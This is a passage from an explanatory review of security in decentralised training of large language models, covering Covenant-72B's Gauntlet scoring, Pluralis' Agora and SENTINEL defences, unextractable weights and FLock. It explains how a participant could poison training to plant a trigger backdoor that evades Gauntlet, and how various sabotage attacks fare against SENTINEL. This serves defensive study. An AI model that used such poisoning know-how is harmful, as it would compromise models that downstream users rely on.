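$$\hat\Delta_k=Q\big(\mathrm{Top}(\beta e_k+\Delta_k)\big),\qquad e_k\leftarrow \beta e_k+\Delta_k-\hat\Delta_k,\qquad w_{t+1}=w_t+\frac{\alpha}{R}\sum_{k=1}^{R}\hat\Delta_k$$

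Here $\Delta_k$ is the client's update and $e_k$ is what the client left unsent in earlier rounds. Top keeps the 64 largest numbers in every block of 4,096, and $Q$ rounds each of them to two bits. $R$ is the number of clients whose updates count in the round. $\beta$ is 0.95, and the step size $\alpha$ was 1 for most of the run.

Suppose an update has four numbers, (5, −3, 1, 0), and the client may send only one. It sends the 5 and keeps (0, −3, 1, 0). If its next update is (1, −3, 0, 0), it adds 95% of what it kept, gets (1, −5.85, 0.95, 0) and sends −5.85. Small changes thus reach the model once they have built up. Compression reduced each update to about 2 gigabytes, and the clients spent only about 70 seconds per round exchanging updates. However, anyone who wants to verify an update by recomputing it needs the client's unsent remainder as well as its text.

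Each client uploaded its update to an online storage folder that everyone on the network could find and read. In each round, a separate program, the validator, chose up to 20 updates. Every client then downloaded those updates and computed the same average itself, so nobody had to trust a server to combine them correctly.

On average, 24.4 clients submitted updates in each round, and the validator used 16.9 of those updates. At least 70 different clients contributed over the whole run. The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta had trained in a data centre on nearly twice as much text. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 80.6%, compared with 84.3% for LLaMA-2-70B. The models differ in their training data and methods, but the comparison suggests that open participation did not ruin the result.

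### How Gauntlet scores an update

The validator's scoring method, Gauntlet, measures whether an update helps the model. It does not repeat the client's training, which would take as much computing power as the training itself. For a small batch of text $B$, the score is the reduction in the prediction error, or loss:

$$s_k(B)=\mathcal{L}(w_t;B)-\mathcal{L}(w_t^{+k};B)$$

where $w_t^{+k}$ is the model after the validator has applied only client $k$'s update.

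This score alone would not stop a client from copying someone else's update and claiming payment for it. Gauntlet therefore assigns each client its own portion of the training text and calculates the score on both that text and random text. An honest client's update should improve the model most on the text the client has just trained on. If the update improves the model more on random text, the client gets a negative score.

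Suppose the loss is 2.50 before the update. Client 1 trains honestly, and its update lowers the loss to 2.46 on its assigned text and 2.48 on random text. Client 2 submits a copy of that update. Client 1 never trained on client 2's text, so the loss there falls only to about 2.48, the same as on random text. Client 2's two scores differ only by chance, so the copy fails about half the time.

One round is therefore weak evidence, especially since the validator tests only some clients each round, on little text. Gauntlet uses OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games, to combine the results into a long-term ranking. Honest clients rise in this ranking because they win most of their comparisons, unlike clients that copy. The validator also runs quick checks on every client, such as whether it is online and has the current model version.

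Finally, Gauntlet scales each update relative to the median length, so a single very large update cannot dominate the average. This is similar to the limit in RoFL, but the validator can read the updates, so clients do not need to prove anything about them.

These checks suit a network that pays its clients, where laziness and copying are the most obvious ways to cheat. They also raise the compute needed for each fake identity, which has to train on its own text. But five fake clients with genuine hardware would still make up almost 30% of a typical round.

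Gauntlet has no obvious defence against a backdoor. An attacker could train properly on its assigned text and add a few hundred documents that contain a trigger. The update would still improve the model most on the assigned text and have a normal length, and the validator's test batches would almost certainly not contain the trigger. Averaging with honest clients' updates would dilute the backdoor, but the attacker could repeat the attack in every round.

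Lidin and colleagues evaluated the model's quality and training speed, but did not test Gauntlet against a planned attack. The validator excluded about seven submissions per round on average, for reasons the researchers say include failed checks and poor quality. Nobody knows how many came from attackers. The model's good test scores make it unlikely that anyone seriously damaged its general abilities, but a backdoor would not affect those scores.

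### Why the validator needs the training text

Gauntlet can compare assigned with unassigned text only because the validator has a copy of both. Covenant AI converted the text to tokens in advance and put it in online storage so everyone could work from the same files.

When a clinic trains on its own patient records, the validator has no copy of them to test the update on. The clinic could send some of the records, but those would no longer be private, and the validator could not tell whether they were genuine. A dishonest participant could train on one invented sentence, repeated thousands of times, and submit that sentence as a sample of its data. The loss on the sample would fall sharply even though the update was worthless.

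If the validator instead tested every update on public text, it could no longer detect copying, because no text would belong to a particular client. It would also penalise clients with unusual data. If the clinic's update lowered the loss on notes about a rare disease by 0.30 but raised it on ordinary web text by 0.01, the validator would measure only the increase and give the clinic a negative score. FLTrust has a similar weakness.

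Because the clinic's update is readable, it could also leak the clinic's text. Secure aggregation could hide the update, but the validator could then calculate only one score for the whole group.

### The validator's power and the break with Bittensor

The validator decides whose updates enter the model, and clients average whatever set it announces, so a dishonest validator could favour its own clients and exclude others. Outsiders can read the updates and the training text, so they could recalculate a suspicious score if they knew which batch the validator had used. They could not check scores this way if the training data were private.

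The run also depended on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in a cryptocurrency called TAO. Bittensor consists of many subnets, each with its own developer and task, and Covenant-72B used Subnet 3. On 9 April 2026, a month after publishing the model, Covenant AI left the network. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, claimed Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves still controlled the network. Dare alleged that Steeves effectively controlled the group of three people who jointly authorise its upgrades. He also accused Steeves of suspending payments to Covenant's subnets, shutting down their infrastructure, restricting the team's control over its chat channels, and selling tokens to put pressure on the company.

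Steeves denied most of this the next day, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). He said that he could not suspend payments, and that he had sold less than 1% of his investment in Dare's teams, because their subnets were not running. He admitted temporarily stopping Dare from deleting posts, but did not respond to the claim that he controlled upgrades.

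The published statements do not show who was right about upgrades, but Steeves acknowledged that his sales had affected the payments, as any purchase or sale on Bittensor does. A large investor therefore needs no special authority to reduce the reward for honest work on a subnet. This matters for security because Gauntlet relies on payments to attract enough honest clients.

The dispute did not affect the finished model, since Covenant AI had already published its parameters under an open licence. Dare said that the company would continue decentralised training elsewhere. Other teams remain on Bittensor. BrandingBuzz.Agency's *Distributed AI Takes Center Stage as Exploit Summit Charts Bittensor's Next Chapter* (2026), a press release from October, mentions an eight-billion-parameter run by the Chutes team, which put the cost at $6,500. This promotional release is evidence that training continues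 on Bittensor, but not that it is secure.

### Runs with approved participants

For comparison, Lidin and colleagues describe two earlier internet-based runs that admitted only approved participants. INTELLECT-1 has 10 billion parameters and trained on one trillion tokens, using up to 14 machines with eight H100 processors each. Psyche Consilience has 40 billion parameters and had trained on 1.2 trillion tokens at the checkpoint they tested.

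Approving participants limits fake identities and also allows a design in which individual updates are harder to inspect. The machines in INTELLECT-1 combined their updates by all-reduce, which usually adds up the numbers as they pass from one machine to the next. Covenant's clients instead published their complete individual updates, which the validator needed for its scores.

The comparison covers model quality and training speed, so it does not show how well INTELLECT-1 or Consilience would have withstood a malicious participant. If no attack occurred, that may be because of how participants were selected, so the absence of attacks would be weak evidence of how strong the technical checks were.

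### Pluralis-8B and the Agora system

Clients in the runs above needed data-centre hardware. Pluralis Research let people take part with consumer graphics processors by splitting the model between participants. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes the software and its public test in July 2026, a run called Pluralis-8B. The run trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages. It took 40 days and used 330 contributor nodes, along with a few that Pluralis operated.

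Agora divides the model's layers into seven consecutive stages. Each contributor, or worker, holds only one stage, and many workers hold copies of the same stage. Programs called trainers select batches of text and send each batch through one worker per stage. The workers' outputs, called activations, pass forward through the stages, and gradients then pass back. Workers with the same stage occasionally average a small part of their parameters to keep their copies similar.

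Contributors joined 669 times and left 607 times during the run. The final model came close to one that Pluralis trained centrally for comparison, and the network achieved 63% of the efficiency of a centralised system with H100 processors. In separate tests with a one-billion-parameter model, training suffered only when fewer than about 85% of workers took part in the averaging, and it recovered once the system removed the failing workers.

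These results show good reliability, but they do not measure resistance to sabotage. The trainers can route batches around a crashed worker because it stops responding, but a malicious worker can keep responding with plausible but wrong numbers.

Agora screens newcomers mainly through a program called the Authorizer, which checks their software package and assigns them to a stage that needs more workers. However, contributors own their machines, so they may be able to pass the check and then run different software. A single Authorizer also controls who joins and where they work, which gives it considerable power.

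### Why splitting the model exposes it to more attacks

When each client holds the whole model, a malicious client can do harm only through its update, which the network can reject before combining it with the others. In a split model, each worker's output goes directly into the next worker's calculation. A false activation from the second stage corrupts everything the later stages compute for that batch, and false gradients corrupt what the earlier stages compute in the backward pass. An honest worker that receives bad input will also produce strange output, so it may look like the attacker.

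Splitting the model also means that a small number of attackers can affect many batches. If 10% of the workers at each of seven stages are malicious and the trainers choose workers at random, the share of batches that pass through at least one of them is

$$1-0.9^7\approx 52\%$$

Training on private data would also expose it to the workers, because they process the text itself or activations computed from it. This is not a concern with public web pages.

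### SENTINEL

*SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence for split models. It also comes from Pluralis, but its experiments were separate from the Pluralis-8B run, so the results do not measure that run's resistance to attack.

SENTINEL places trusted programs called verifiers between the stages. For each stage, a verifier keeps a running average $m$ of the activations $h$ from its $d$ workers:

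$$m_t=\beta\,m_{t-1}+(1-\beta)\,\frac1d\sum_{r=1}^{d}h_t^{(r)}$$

With $\beta=0.9$, each new set of activations contributes a tenth of the average. The verifier uses four measures of how far each worker's output is from this average, including the mean difference and the share of numbers whose sign is reversed. It does the same for gradients.

The verifier sets its limits from recent normal behaviour. Suppose the median distance is 1.0 and the middle half of the distances lie between 0.9 and 1.1. The verifier multiplies the width of this range, 0.2, by a factor that starts at 1.5, and flags any worker whose distance differs from the median by 0.3 or more. Five violations lead to a ban, though the count goes down by one after 100 steps without a violation. A worker that exceeds the limit by a factor of 100 is banned at once. When a verifier flags a worker, it warns the verifiers at later stages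 so that they do not flag honest workers for the bad input.

In the main test, Dolatabadi and colleagues trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model for 5,000 steps with 128 workers, a quarter of them malicious. The table shows some of the attacks. Without an attack, the final loss was 3.82.

| Attack | Attackers caught | Loss with SENTINEL | Loss without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations replaced by zeros | 100% | 3.81 | 11.76 |
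| Activations from 100 steps earlier | 100% | 3.84 | 7.68 |
| Activations with subtle noise | 100% | 3.83 | 7.68 |
| Gradients replaced by random values | 100% | 3.82 | 9.60 |
| Gradients with subtle noise | 79% | 3.94 | 4.18 |
| Gradients reversed | 0% | 3.89 | 3.89 |
| 1% of gradient signs flipped at random | 0% | 3.99 | 3.98 |

SENTINEL caught the attacks that would have ruined the model. The attacks it missed did less damage, though not a trivial amount. A loss of 3.99 means the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 54 equally likely tokens, compared with 46 at a loss of 3.82.

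SENTINEL's results were less consistent under harder conditions. When 37.5% of workers were malicious and used a mixture of attacks, it caught 92% of them on one dataset, but about one in six of the workers it flagged was honest. The final loss was still nearly normal. In the largest test, with four billion parameters and 176 workers, it caught 69% of the attackers, and the loss rose from 3.67 to 3.71. On a model with 1.2 billion parameters, more than 60% of the workers it flagged for sending old activations were honest.

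An attacker who knew the method and tried to shift the running average gradually was also caught every time. However, all these attacks aimed to disrupt training, not to plant a backdoor. Dolatabadi and colleagues prove that undetected attackers can move the final model only by an amount proportional to the detection limit. But the experiments with RoFL showed that a backdoor for rare inputs may need only a small change.

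SENTINEL also requires the verifiers, the workers with the first and last layers, and everyone who takes part in the first 1,000 steps, when the system learns what is normal, to be honest. The verifiers would be an extension of the trainers, but Agora can admit trainers from outside, so a network that combined SENTINEL with Agora would have to reserve this role for people it trusts. SENTINEL does not check the averaging between workers that hold the same stage. Dolatabadi and colleagues suggest adding a filter such as Krum to do this, and the combination did not noticeably harm training in their test.

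Fewer than half of the workers at every stage may be malicious. If the network assigns $b$ malicious workers at random to $p$ stages with $d$ workers each, this holds with a probability of at least $1-\epsilon$ as long as

$$b\le\frac{dp}{2}-p\sqrt{\frac d2\ln\frac p\epsilon}$$

With seven stages of 47 workers and $\epsilon=0.01$, the formula's guarantee holds if at most 77 of the 329 workers, just under a quarter, are malicious. The formula gives no guarantee for the main test's layout of 16 stages with eight workers each, but in that test the researchers set the share of malicious workers at every stage themselves. If a system sends newcomers wherever workers are scarce, an attacker might also do better than chance by enrolling many fake workers when one stage is short.

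### Keeping the model's weights secret

Splitting the model can also keep its finished parameters, or weights, secret from the people who train them. Pluralis wants to do this so that the network can charge for use of the model and share the income. Covenant AI, by contrast, published its weights.

A worker sees only one stage at a time, but it can leave and rejoin under another name until it has copied them all. With seven stages and random assignment, this would take about 18 attempts on average. Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, try to prevent it by repeatedly changing the weights in ways that cancel out. If one stage ends by multiplying by a matrix $V$ and the next begins by multiplying by $U$, the workers pick a random invertible matrix $T$ and replace these with

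$$V\leftarrow VT,\qquad U\leftarrow T^{-1}U$$

The product $VU$ stays the same, so the model behaves as before. Suppose $V=6$ and $U=5$, so their product is 30. A change with $T=2$ gives $V=12$ and $U=2.5$, and a second change with $T=5$ gives $V=60$ and $U=0.5$. The product is still 30 after each change. But someone who copied $V=12$ after the first change and $U=0.5$ after the second would get a product of 6.

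In tests on models with about 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, 10,000 such changes had almost no effect on the output, and training took 1.6% longer. An attacker who tried to repair mismatched stages by further training needed at least 60% of the tokens required to train a model from scratch. The method assumes that no attacker controls more than a small part of the network's computing power.

This scheme allows the training data and code to remain public, but it does not protect private training data. It could also make sabotage harder to detect. SENTINEL compares activations with a running average, but each change of $T$ changes the activations that pass between stages. The verifiers would have to know $T$ to adjust their averages, or restart them after every change. Outsiders also could not download the model and search it for backdoors.

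### FLock's claim of a 68% reduction

FLock, unlike the systems above, is meant for clients with their own data. It replaces the central server with a blockchain and requires all participants to deposit tokens. Validators score the submitted models, and the system weights each score by the validator's deposit. If validators with deposits of 10, 10 and 80 give scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the result is 0.26, so the validator with the largest deposit mostly determines the outcome. Clients with good scores earn rewards, and those with bad scores can lose their deposits.

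*Scaling Decentralized Learning with FLock* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports a 68% reduction in the success of adversarial attacks on models fine-tuned with FLock. In the test, an attacker added specially optimised text to harmful requests to make a finished model comply, so the figure does not measure resistance to malicious clients. The attack succeeded 38.3% of the time against the original model, Qwen2.5-72B, and 12.1% of the time after federated fine-tuning.

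The paper's eight results for the federated models, one for each client, range from 12.1% to 19.5%, and even the highest is a reduction of 49%. Fine-tuning on a single client's data made the model more vulnerable than before, with attacks succeeding 42% to 49% of the time, so training together seems to have helped. But Cheng and colleagues did not run this test on a model trained with ordinary federated averaging, so the improvement may have nothing to do with the blockchain or the validators.

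A separate experiment measured resistance to a malicious client by having one of eight clients try to plant a backdoor over 200 rounds. The backdoor's success rate reached nearly 90% within 40 rounds with federated averaging and two other standard methods, but stayed close to zero with FLock.

This is direct evidence of resistance, which the Covenant-72B results do not provide, but it comes from a simulation. All eight clients ran on one computing cluster, and each used a public dataset to represent a government agency. The only dishonest party was one client, so the experiment did not test colluding validators or an attacker with many identities. Cheng and colleagues compared FLock only with methods that have no defence against poisoning, not with filters such as Krum.

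They credit the validators with rejecting the malicious updates, but do not explain how the validators recognised them. The attacker designed the backdoor to leave the model's ordinary test scores unchanged, so a validator that measured only general quality should have had trouble detecting it. The attack may also have been unusually strong. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, poisoning 10% of the data of one client out of ten had almost no effect.

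Even if the validators are as effective as the experiment suggests, clients with private data would have to trust them with readable submissions.
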